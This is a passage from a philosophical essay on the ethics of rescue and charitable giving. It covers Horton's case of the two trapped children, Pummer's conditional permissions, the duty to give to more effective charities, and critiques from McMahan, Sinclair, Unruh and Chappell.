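Muñoz finds a similar pattern in cases that involve no sacrifice. Suppose tea and coffee are on a par for you, and someone also offers you a slightly better coffee. You should no longer choose the ordinary coffee, but it is still no worse than the tea. Parfit's later view treats heroic acts the same way. If your reasons to keep your arms are on a par with your reasons to save one child or both, saving one is wrong but no worse than refusing. Muñoz prefers his own account because he thinks saving one is better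 than refusing, which can't be true if the two are on a par.

### Horton's appeal to willingness

Horton keeps the hidden premise and denies that everyone may stay outside. If you are unwilling to lose your arms to save either child, you may save neither. But if you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you cannot reasonably use that loss as an excuse for not saving both. You therefore have to save both, and if you won't, you ought to do the next best thing and save one.

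In the figures, your willingness cancels the permitting reason of 250, so saving neither is both the worst option and wrong. This gives good advice to the rescuer who dislikes one of the children, but it has strange results for people who refuse.

Suppose two people stand outside the building and both let the children die. One was willing all along to go in, but she was equally willing to keep her arms, and she kept them. The other never intended to help. On Horton's view, the first person acted wrongly and the second did not. Pummer objects that "presumably morality does not ask less of scrooges". People are often torn between two options and could wholeheartedly have taken either, which counts against the reply that willing people who stay outside were never really willing.

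Horton's view also implies that making a sacrifice to help others never goes beyond the call of duty. Anyone who gives up their arms must have been willing to, and on his view their willingness made the rescue a duty. Horton accepts this and suggests that the willingness itself goes beyond duty. That preserves something to admire, but most people think the rescue itself was optional.

### If you are not going to save both

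Pummer instead rejects the hidden premise, using a more extreme case. One button saves a hundred children. A second saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Pressing either button makes you fall into a pit of red-hot coals and die in excruciating pain.

Surely you may refuse to press either button. It also seems wrong to press the first, because you would let a child lose a foot for no reason. The hidden premise then implies that if you are not going to save the foot, you ought to let the hundred children die. Pummer finds this implication absurd, and it is a very good reason to reject the premise.

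Pummer replaces it with an account of what you may do given that you are not going to take some option. Philosophers already accept conditional obligations. If you are going to murder someone, you ought to do it gently, but this does not make a gentle murder permissible. Similarly, he thinks you have a *conditional permission* to save one child if you are not going to save both, although saving only one is still wrong.

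To work out what is conditionally permissible, you set aside the options you are not going to take. Of those that remain, you may take the morally best one or any that was permissible to begin with. Applied to the collapsing building, this gives the following results:

| What you have settled | What you may then do |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | save both or neither |
| You are not going to save both | save one or neither |
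| You are going to save at least one | save both |

If you can save one, two or three children at the same cost, you must save all three or none. If you are not going to save all three, you may save two or none, but you may not save only one unless you are not going to save two either.

Deciding against an option is not quite the same as being unable to take it. Suppose you could give up both your arms to save one child's left arm. This would be foolishly generous, but many people think you may favour others over yourself. Now suppose the same sacrifice could also save a second child's life. Saving only the arm might then be so disrespectful to the second child that it would be worse than doing nothing. In that case, you ought to do nothing if you are not going to save the life, even though saving the arm would have been permissible if it had been the only way to help anyone. Pummer's account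 allows for this, and he thinks disrespect matters less in Horton's case because the rescuer still saves a life.

You get the conditional permission by deciding not to save both children, which may make it look like a reward for a bad decision, but it doesn't excuse you. Until the building falls, you can still change your mind, and you may not save just one. McMahan tried to make a similar point by suggesting that saving one is wrong but not impermissible. Pummer's distinction is easier to understand, because an act can clearly be wrong and still be acceptable compared with what else you might do.

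### A promise to meet a friend for lunch

Muñoz's view explains why the hidden premise fails, and he argues for it partly by applying it to another puzzle, from Frances Kamm. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch but could instead save a life at great personal cost. You may do nothing rather than save the life, and you may break the promise in order to save the life, but you may not break the promise in order to do nothing.

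This is puzzling if permissibility is like height. If Ann is at least as tall as Ben, and Ben is at least as tall as Cara, then Ann is at least as tall as Cara. But you may choose doing nothing over the rescue, and the rescue over lunch, even though you may not choose doing nothing over lunch.

You can combine this with Horton's case by supposing that you pass the collapsing building on your way to lunch, and that your promise gives you a requiring reason of 20 to go. If your permitting reason of 250 always counted in favour of doing nothing, it would be permissible to stand up your friend and sit on a bench. Muñoz answers that the permitting reason depends on which options you are comparing. It lets you do nothing rather than lose your arms, but it doesn't let you do nothing rather than go to lunch, because going to lunch wouldn't cost you your arms.

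| Option | Requiring reason | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Save both | 200 | yes |
| Save one | 100 | no, because you could save both |
| Go to lunch | 20 | yes, because saving both would cost your arms |
| Do nothing | 0 | no, because you could go to lunch |

Kamm's own explanation is that the rescue has more to justify it than the promise does, although the promise can require greater effort. Muñoz replies that this does not fit the combined case. If saving one child were easier to justify than going to lunch, anything that made saving only one wrong would make going to lunch wrong too. But the chance to save both children makes it wrong to save only one and leaves going to lunch permissible.

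He extends the view to a case from Dale Dorsey in which you could beat up a stranger called Roy, take his money, and use it either to buy yourself a car or to save ten lives. Suppose you may buy a car rather than save the ten, and may rob Roy to save the ten. You still may not rob Roy to buy a car. The car costs the same in both comparisons, so the difference must be in what your interest in it can justify. That interest may count against a duty to do good but not against Roy's rights. Believers in constraints who deny that a killer's own survival lowers the threshold say much the same.

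This is the most complete of the solutions, because the permission that makes heroism optional also explains the cases of the children and the lunch. But the figures depend on the assumption that you have no permitting reason to save one child rather than two. Muñoz (2019), in *What We Owe to Ourselves*, traces the permission to rights that we hold against ourselves. You may keep your arms because they are yours, and you may also waive this right, as you can with a right against anyone else. But ownership often includes some freedom to choose who benefits. You can usually give your coat to whomever you like, so someone could ask why the same isn't true of your arms.

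### What the second child can complain about

Gordon-Solmon (2020) answers that the permission to save neither child protects your interest in keeping your arms, which is the only interest of yours that counts against the moral reasons to save both. Once you sacrifice your arms, you have no interest left that counts against saving the second child, so if you save only one, you wrong the other.

This fits Steuwer's idea that an act is wrong because of the complaint somebody could make about it. If you stay outside, you can tell each child's parents that saving their child would have meant losing your arms. If you go in and save one child, you cannot say this to the other child's parents, because you lost your arms anyway.

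Gordon-Solmon holds that the balance of moral reasons favours saving one child over saving neither, even though, of these two options, only saving one wrongs somebody. The wronged child's complaint is about what you failed to do for that child, so it gives you no reason to abandon the other one too. If you stayed outside, nobody would have a justified complaint against you, but you would be letting a second child die to avoid a complaint about the first.

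So Gordon-Solmon's account explains the zero in the table, and together with Muñoz's it gives a better answer to Horton than either does alone. People who believe in a broader right to use their bodies as they please will not be convinced. But Pummer doubts that any such right is strong enough to justify saving one person rather than many when the cost to you is the same.

### Denying that it is wrong to save only one

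You could also avoid the problem by holding that a person who gives up their arms to save a child does nothing wrong, whoever else they leave behind. Emma Curran's thesis *Doing Less Than Best* (2023) rejects Horton's and Pummer's arguments for a conditional obligation to do the most good. Some philosophers think that our reasons to make sacrifices for others can recommend a sacrifice but never require it. That view would permit saving only one child, but it would also permit letting a child drown to keep your coat dry.

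Fried's argument has a more specific appeal, which is that people can usually be as selective as they like with favours. If you had no duty to save either child, you seem to have done both a favour by even considering it. But suppose you are already holding up the beam and have lost the use of your arms. One child is out, and the other will crawl through if you stand still for another second. It would plainly be wrong to let go. Choosing between the two gaps also makes no difference to your arms, so it is hard to see why it should matter that you make this choice before going in.

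The case is less clear if saving the second child would require a slightly greater sacrifice. In *Supererogation and Optimisation* (2024), Barry and Lazar examine a view they call Symmetry, which applies the usual standard to the additional sacrifice. If people are normally required to give up a toe to save a child, then under Symmetry someone who is giving up both arms to save one child must also give up a toe to save another. This seems reasonable in principle, though the toe might feel like a lot to ask of someone who is already losing both arms.

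Whether you must choose the better rescue is also less clear when it leaves out the person you would otherwise save. In Pummer's example, you can give up your arms to save either one child or five others. He thinks it is wrong to save the one, because it would be wrong if neither rescue required a sacrifice, and adding the same sacrifice to both makes no difference. Taurek would reject the first premise. But on Muñoz's reading, he could still agree with Horton about the two children, because saving the second requires no further sacrifice.

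### Praise for a wrong act

Much of the resistance to saying that saving only one child is wrong comes from the thought that the rescuer deserves praise. Pummer (2021), in *Impermissible yet Praiseworthy*, argues that a person can act wrongly, without excuse, and still deserve praise overall, even more than someone who permissibly saves nobody. He develops this argument in chapter 4 of *The Rules of Rescue*.

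Someone who stays outside has a good justification, but does nothing for either child. Someone who saves one child gives up their arms for a stranger's life, which is far more than morality could demand, though they are seriously at fault for ignoring the second child. An act is wrong if there is even one alternative that the agent could not justify rejecting, but in deciding whether to praise someone, we can weigh the courage and generosity of the whole act against the fault.

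How we judge a rescuer who saves only one child depends partly on their motives. If they panicked and forgot about the larger gap, they may have an excuse. If they simply liked one child better, the sacrifice is still impressive. If they left the other child to die because of the colour of his skin, many people would find it hard to praise them at all, even though they made the same sacrifice to save a life.

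We would therefore probably thank the rescuer and also ask how they could have left the other child there. Neither reaction would be appropriate toward the person who stayed outside.

### How strong a duty this supports

This case is the best evidence for the *conditional view*, which lets you stay out of the building but requires you to save both children if you go in. The strict view requires everyone to go in. The reasons view permits you to go in and save only one child, as long as you admit that you had more reason to save both.

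Pummer and Muñoz show that the conditional view does not favour staying at home over rescuing one child from the burning house, though it seemed to. Someone who will not save both children may still save one, and it is better if they do.

The duty may not cover every small improvement. If Pummer is right that you may save a hundred people rather than a different hundred and one, having to give up your arms to save either group would hardly remove that permission. With the two children, the better rescue saves twice as many people, including the child the other rescue would save, so there is no reason to choose the other.

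## Giving $6,000 to the charity that saves fewer lives

Suppose you could give away $6,000. One charity would need all of it to save a stranger's life, while another could save two lives at $3,000 each. Suppose too that losing the money would hurt you enough to make keeping it permissible. Many people would say that if you don't have to give at all, you may give to whichever charity you like. In *Whether and Where to Give*, Pummer calls this the common assumption. He has put it to at least three hundred people and estimates that about half of them found it plausible.

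Effective altruism is the project of using time and money to help others as much as possible. *Conditional effective altruism* is the view that if you are going to give to charity, you ought to pick the charity that would do the most good with your gift. It does not require you to give any particular amount. The differences between charities can be very large. In an example that Pummer repeats, $40,000 pays either to train one guide dog in the United States or for operations that restore the sight of two thousand people in Africa.

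### From an arm to a bank transfer

The argument for the conditional view starts from rescues like the one in the collapsing building, where it seemed permissible to save neither child but wrong to save only one. Pummer uses a case in which the two groups do not overlap. One stranger is stuck on a railway track and a hundred are stuck on another, and a runaway train is heading down each track. You can stop either train by putting your arm in front of it, but you can't reach both in time. You may keep your arm, but if you sacrifice it, it seems wrong to save the one person instead of the hundred.

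Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, make a similar claim about saving one stranger rather than five, and build a general argument on it:

1. It is wrong to give up your arm to save one stranger when giving it up would save five others.
2. The best explanation is a principle they call *Costless Good*. It is wrong to bear a cost in order to do some good when you could do more good at the same cost.
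3. Giving $6,000 to the less effective charity does less good than giving the same sum to the other one, and costs you the same.
4. So it is wrong to give to the less effective charity, even if you may keep the money.

Costless Good is controversial, partly because some philosophers doubt that there is such a thing as the general good. Horton and Pummer therefore offer a weaker principle, *Costless Aid*. On this principle, someone has a claim to your aid if they are badly enough off and you can benefit them enough, and it is wrong to bear a cost to satisfy one set of claims when you could satisfy a weightier set at the same cost.

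The weaker principle still implies that it is wrong to save one life instead of two, but it does not apply to a choice between two opera houses, since nobody has a claim to a better opera. Its implications for a choice between an opera house and a hospital are less clear, because a gift to the opera satisfies no claims. If the principle covers only people who set out to satisfy claims, it implies that it is wrong to save one life instead of two, but does not imply that it is wrong to save none and pay for new scenery. The principle avoids this result only if a gift that satisfies no claims counts as satisfying the least weighty set of claims.

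You might object that money is different from an arm, because you own the money and may spend it as you please. Pummer replies with the case of someone who owns $1,000 but enjoys helping people so much that giving it away would be no sacrifice. If she could save a life with it, it would be wrong not to. So owning money does not by itself entitle you to let someone die when saving them would be no sacrifice, and it is hard to see why it would entitle you to let an additional person die when saving them would require no extra sacrifice.

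### Distance, statistics and the child in the pond

A rescuer usually sees the person in danger, whereas a donor never meets the people she saves, and often nobody can tell afterwards who they were. In *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer tests such differences one at a time. In one case, you are hiking abroad when a red dot on your digital map marks an emergency. Behind a high wall, a boulder is rolling towards a stranger. For a certain sum, you can tap a button on your phone to move a bulldozer into the boulder's path.

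Pummer thinks that if you have to pay when the stranger is ten feet away, you also have to pay when the stranger is a thousand miles away. He thinks it makes no difference whether tapping the dot opens a live video of the stranger screaming, whether injustice put the stranger in danger, or whether many other people could pay instead, as long as you know they won't.

This is convincing about distance. The lack of an identifiable beneficiary is a harder problem, because it usually comes with a difference in how much each person stands to gain. Suppose the less effective charity will spend your $6,000 on an operation that is certain to save one patient. The more effective charity will protect two thousand children from malaria, reducing each child's risk of death by one in a thousand. On average this saves two children. If the risks are independent, there is about a 14% chance that it saves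 nobody.

Pummer agrees that uncertainty can weaken a reason to help, and that how a risk is spread over a group can matter. But he thinks that reasons to help different people add up, so two thousand small reductions in risk can outweigh one certain rescue. Someone who compares complaints one pair at a time, as Steuwer does, should help the patient, who would otherwise die, because helping the children would reduce each child's risk of death by only one in a thousand. Costless Aid does not settle the matter until we know whether such a small reduction benefits a child enough to give that child a claim.

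You are on your way to the bank to donate your only $6,000 to a charity that would save two people when you see a child drowning in a pond. Saving the child would cost you all $6,000. Pummer's most disputed verdict about giving is that you must walk past the pond and make the donation, unless there is very little chance that it will save more people than the rescue would. This follows from the duty to save the larger number if distance and vividness make no difference.

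Many people who accept his other conclusions will still find this very hard to believe. They could appeal to Tenenbaum's example of Sam, who may keep wading towards a smiling baby after she learns that two others are drowning elsewhere. But Sam is already on her way to the baby, whereas you are on your way to the bank. A simpler explanation is that meeting the child gives you a special reason to help. If so, rescues and donations are less similar than the argument requires.

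The similarity also creates a problem for the assumption that you may keep the money. If you had no plans to donate and came across the drowning child, it would look very bad to let the child die so that you could keep $6,000. If donating is morally like rescuing, it should look just as bad to keep the $6,000 when donating it would save two people. So the comparison that supports the conditional duty may also support an unconditional one.

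Others doubt that giving to charity is much like rescuing someone. Larry Temkin, drawing on the economist Angus Deaton, argued in 2022 that outside aid can weaken local institutions and may do more harm than good. Pummer assumes that the charities he discusses do good overall and harm nobody. If that is false of some charity, the constraint against doing harm may rule out giving to it before you compare results. He also assumes that a charity that does a lot of good with the average dollar will do a lot with yours, which may not be true if the charity already has more money than it can use.

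### A lifetime of opportunities

You may come across one drowning child in your life, but you can donate every day. Someone who earns $60,000 a year could spend all of it saving twenty people at $3,000 each. If you considered each $3,000 by itself, you might have to give it up every time, and you would soon have nothing left.

Pummer avoids this by letting sacrifices over your whole life strengthen your permitting reason on each occasion. Suppose, for illustration, that the requiring reason to save a stranger has a strength of 100. Your permitting reason to keep $3,000 starts at 30 and grows by 5 with every gift you have already made. You must then give fourteen times, after which your permitting reason reaches 100 and you may stop. A miser who has never given anything has no past sacrifices to use as an excuse. Pummer thinks that people who have already made very large sacrifices for others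 may not have to make any more, however small the sacrifice and however much good it would do.

This makes the duty to give much less demanding. But if your past donations permit you to keep the next $3,000, and distance makes no difference, they should also permit you to let a child drown in a pond in front of you to save $3,000. Hardly anyone thinks a generous donor may do that. You could reply that rescuing everyone you meet would cost you very little over a lifetime, because you will meet so few people who need it. But the child in the pond costs as much to save as a child abroad, so the reply works only if you count the cost of rescues separately from the cost of donations. Someone who thinks distance is irrelevant has no obvious reason to do so.

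Pummer's final conclusion, which Sinclair quotes in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, is partly unconditional. The conclusion is that a significant proportion of us must spend at least 10 percent of our time and money helping others, and that if we spend exactly 10 percent, we must spend it "in the most cost-effective way available."

For someone who earns $60,000, the minimum of 10 percent is $6,000 a year. A donor who is free to keep that sum must therefore be outside the group Pummer has in mind or have already given her share. The conclusion also leaves open how to judge someone who gives 20 percent, half of it to the best charity and half to a mediocre one. She does more good than someone who gives only the minimum, all of it to the best charity. Costless Good implies that she should still have given the full 20 percent to the best charity, if doing so would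 have cost her no more.

Muñoz remarks in a review that Pummer defends both pervasive duties to help and extensive freedom to do as we please in *The Rules of Rescue*, where one might have expected him to defend only one of them. The two are compatible because your freedom to decline to help depends on what you have already done for others.

### The only person who did any good

McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, starts with Leona Helmsley, an American businesswoman who left billions of dollars to a charitable trust whose stated priority was caring for dogs. She had deleted a clause in an earlier version of its mission statement that included medical care for poor people, especially children. McMahan thinks most of the money was hers only legally. In his view, she had no moral right to keep it and therefore no right to decide where it went, so it should have gone wherever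 it would do the most good. His puzzle is about the part she could permissibly have kept.

He approaches it through an example from Kagan. You run into a burning building and find a child and a caged bird. You can carry only one of them, and you save the bird. This seems wrong, even if you had no duty to go in. But suppose a crowd of people permissibly stayed outside. The question is whether you can be the only person who acted wrongly when you are also the only one who did any good.

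McMahan answers that she can in this case. Once you are inside, you have already taken the risk, and you can save the child without further sacrifice. You would have the same duty to the child if the crowd had thrown you in against your will.

McMahan then changes the example so that the child is in another part of the building, near a different entrance. You have time to use only one entrance, and you love birds, so you go in and save the bird. Now you could never have saved the child without making a sacrifice. McMahan thinks most giving is like this, because donors choose the charity first and lose the money only when they give it. On this view, saving one life with your $6,000 when you could have saved two need not be wrong in the way that saving the bird was when the child was beside it.

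On this explanation, what a donor must do depends heavily on timing. Many American donors pay money into an account that can be used only for charity, and choose the charity months later. By then the money is gone whatever they choose, so on McMahan's explanation they must pick the charity that saves two people. A donor who writes a cheque directly to a charity gives up the same $6,000 and can save the same people, so it is strange if she has more freedom. The order of events matters if it changes what each option costs the donor, but when the donor with the cheque chooses between the charities, she would lose $6,000 either way.

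McMahan is not comfortable with his explanation either. He supports effective altruism, and finds it counterintuitive that you may use the bird's entrance when the child's is no more dangerous. He also notes that his reasoning seems to have a worse implication, that you may injure someone for no reason. Suppose you can save a victim from an attacker in two ways, both so dangerous to you that you need not do either, and only one would injure the attacker. If the danger to you makes both optional until you act, it seems you may choose the one that injures the attacker.

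Pummer answers the puzzle more directly by treating the donor like the rescuer of the two children. Someone who keeps the money can point to the cost of giving, but someone who gives to the less effective charity can't, because the better gift would have cost no more. This explains the verdict without appealing to timing. As with the children, it does not mean that giving nothing is better than giving to the less effective charity.

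Another worry is practical: donors who learn that their gifts are wrong will stop giving. Pummer replies that this would not make the view false, and that the view could still do good overall if only a few donors switched to a much better charity. That depends on how much better the charity is. In the $6,000 case, each donor who switches saves one more life and each who quits saves one fewer, so at least as many must switch as quit to make up for the loss. If the better charity saved a hundred people instead of two, one donor who switched would make up for ninety-nine who quit.

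### A cause close to your heart

Helmsley cared about dogs and apparently disliked most people, so giving to people would have meant sacrificing more than money. Someone whose brother died of a rare disease may likewise find it painful to support anything but research into that disease. According to McMahan, such feelings make it harder to argue for a conditional duty. If losing the money is enough to make a gift optional, then losing the money and also giving up the chance to support a cause you care about must be more than enough.

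Pummer accepts that you may give $1,000 to a charity for blind people that is close to your heart, even if another charity would do slightly more good. But he denies that every attachment is enough to justify doing less good. In another version of the railway case, you lose an arm if you save the one person, and you lose an arm and get a mild sore throat if you save the hundred. It still seems wrong to save only the one.

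This shows what is wrong with McMahan's argument. You may refuse to lose an arm and get a sore throat when you could lose nothing instead. It does not follow that you may lose an arm saving only one person so that you avoid a sore throat. In that comparison you lose the arm either way, so avoiding the sore throat is the only thing that could justify your choice.

The same method applies to the $6,000. Suppose the requiring reason to save a life has a strength of 100, and that your attachment to a cause gives you a permitting reason of 120 to support it rather than another:

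| The gift you prefer | Total reason for it | The alternative | Verdict on the gift you prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save one life | 100 + 120 | Save two lives (200) | may |
| Save one life | 100 + 120 | Save three lives (300) | wrong |
| Care for a few dogs (requiring reason of 5) | 5 + 120 | Save two lives (200) | wrong |

A weaker attachment, of 50 for instance, would not justify saving one life rather than two. The conditional duty is therefore strictest when you feel the same about both charities. Pummer thinks this happens often, for example when two charities both fight blindness and one does it much more cheaply. He also suspects that a setback to your projects is a weaker excuse than a setback to your own well-being.

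The weak point of this defence is how much an attachment should count, just as the size of the multiplier was for Scheffler. A donor who says that her brother's disease matters more to her than a second stranger's life is not obviously making a mistake, and Pummer has no formula to show that she is. But many donors have no such attachment. They chose a charity because someone stopped them in the street, and they could switch to a better one without giving up anything they care about.

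### Whether the argument assumes a duty to optimise

Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, objects that Horton and Pummer are only half-hearted in rejecting consequentialism. They seem to assume that you must do the most good unless something excuses you, usually the sacrifice you would have to make. When two options require the same sacrifice, it can't excuse you from choosing the one that does more good, so you must choose that one. A thorough non-consequentialist would deny that we have this general duty, and would start from our particular duties and the claims people have against us.

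This alternative can explain the building case equally well. Each child has a claim to be saved, and as Gordon-Solmon argued, you cannot cite the loss of your arms as a reason not to save the second child if you will lose them anyway. This explanation does not depend on a general duty to do good, so the case does not support one. If a gift goes beyond what you owe anyone, it is not wrong just because you could have done more good with it.

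Costless Aid answers part of this objection, since it is about claims. Sinclair grants that one could build an argument on claims, but thinks it would prove much less. The argument would apply only to gifts that satisfy claims, and it would rely on extensive, disputable duties to rescue individual people. When people's claims conflict, it might not always require you to help the larger number. A follower of Taurek could still give the $6,000 to the charity that saves one person, because that person is not among the two the other charity would save.

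In *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer does not assume a duty to promote the good. Wilkinson writes in a review that this distinguishes the book from most earlier arguments for a general duty to be an effective altruist. Pummer starts from the claim that you have a requiring reason to help a person whenever you can. Sinclair therefore questioned that claim in his 2024 reply. He agrees that you have such a reason when a child is drowning in front of you, but doubts that you have one whenever somebody somewhere needs $3,000.

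Sinclair thinks that what matters is whether you have engaged with the person's plight, not how distant or vivid it is. In one example, George dials a wrong number in New York and reaches Roman, a stranger in Massachusetts, who collapses during the call. George must get help, although Roman is far away. In another, you cycle to work past a school with a faulty gate. A five-year-old has slipped through it and is about to fall into a river. You could have saved the child if you had been on the lookout, but you didn't notice. Sinclair thinks you have not committed the kind of wrong you would commit by leaving a child in a pond, even if you had warned the authorities for years that this would happen.

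He explains the difference by what a refusal expresses. If you ignore someone whose plight is right in front of you, we can presume that you value them less than the minimum morality requires. A permitting reason, such as having to save your sister instead, defeats this presumption. If you never engaged with the person, there was no presumption to defeat, so you don't need an excuse. Most donors know about global poverty only as the cyclist knows about the gate.

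The example of the cyclist proves less than it seems to, because she didn't know there was a child to save, whereas you know that $6,000 will save two people. Sinclair replies that you don't know *which* people, but Barnett's example of the islanders makes it doubtful that this matters. If you knew that one of the children at the school was in the river, but not which one, you would still have to stop.

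Engagement also leads to odd results when you choose between charities. Suppose the less effective charity sends you a photograph of the girl it will treat, and you spend an evening reading about her. The more effective charity sends only statistics. On Sinclair's view, you may have a requiring reason to help the girl and none to help the two people you have read nothing about. A good fundraising letter could then give you a duty to save fewer lives. Sinclair could reply that you ought to engage with the others too. He accepts that failing to engage can be wrong, as when an abusive father does not think to check on his child in the bath, but he thinks this depends on an expectation that people will look out for those in their care. He denies that we can simply assume a similar responsibility for strangers.

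Sinclair's view fits the pond case better than Pummer's does. If you walk past the drowning child to make your donation, you turn away from someone whose plight you have fully taken in, and most people think that is worse than failing to donate. Sinclair also allows that not giving may be a different kind of wrong, but he denies that examples alone can show it is the same wrong, without a theory of where requiring reasons come from.

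### When the stakes are very high

If the number of people you help matters so much, it makes sense to consider people in the distant future too, since there may be vastly more of them. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill argue that how good we can expect an option to be depends mostly on its effects on the very long run. They think this claim about value implies a claim about what we ought to do, even for people who are not consequentialists.

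The link between the two is a *stakes-sensitivity* principle, which Chappell quotes and defends in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*. With that principle as its first premise, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When very much good is at stake, no serious constraint applies and personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.
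3. In those decisions, the near-best options are near-best for the far future.
4. So in those decisions, one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future.

The first premise applies only when no serious constraint would be violated, so it does not permit you to kill anyone for the sake of the future. As Chappell points out, even someone who thinks constraints are absolute could accept it. An absolutist would have to reject an earlier, stronger version, which Mogensen describes in *Staking Our Future* as holding that constraints and prerogatives tend to be insignificant when the stakes are high.

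Someone who believes in prerogatives could attack the second premise. One gift of $6,000 may be a modest sacrifice, but the future will be just as large afterward, so the argument applies again to your next $6,000. If the total cost over a lifetime counts, the sacrifice does not stay minor. This objection limits how much you must give, but it does not help you choose between a charity that protects future people and one that fights malaria, because both would take the same amount of your money.

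The better premise to reject is the stakes-sensitivity principle itself, as Charlotte Unruh does in *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*. She thinks the principle treats beneficence as an unlimited duty that only a prerogative can outweigh, an objection much like Sinclair's to Horton and Pummer. On her view, the duty to help others is itself limited. You have to help often enough, but you may choose whom to help and when, and you need not do what is best for others even when doing so would require little sacrifice.

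Chappell thinks this is far too lax. Suppose your finger is on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person. You can't decently take your finger away without pressing the button and explain that you are committed to promoting music instead. If a second button would support the arts, some people might think you could press that one instead, but not if the first would prevent a genocide. This seems right, and it is a serious objection to unlimited latitude. But in these cases you are certain to help and can do so without sacrificing anything, whereas arguments about the far future usually involve a very small chance of helping an enormous number of people.

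A reader of Chappell's post mentions an objection of Mogensen's that fits such cases better. Even if the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's benefits, the strength of your reason to bring it about may not be. Suppose your $6,000 could either save two people from malaria or have a one in a billion chance of saving ten trillion future people. The second option saves ten thousand lives on average, but it gives each future person only a one in a billion chance of being saved. On a limited view of aggregation, a claim that weak may not count against a claim to be saved from almost certain death, just as a claim to be spared a headache does not. Chappell doubts that one can separate value from reasons in this way, because it is strange to say that people have more reason to bring about one outcome when everyone should prefer another.

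He also suggests a weaker reading of "ought". A good person wants to act well, not just avoid wrongdoing, so the principle might be about what we have most reason to do when a lot is at stake, whether or not it is our duty. The principle is much easier to accept on this reading, but it no longer implies that a donor who chooses the malaria charity does anything wrong.

A donor who saves one person for $6,000 when she could have saved two with about the same certainty can't justify her choice by rejecting the principle for what it implies about long shots. Each of those two people has as much to lose as the one she saves, so on any view that lets numbers matter, she has more reason to save the two. If she has no special tie to her charity, she should give to the other one.
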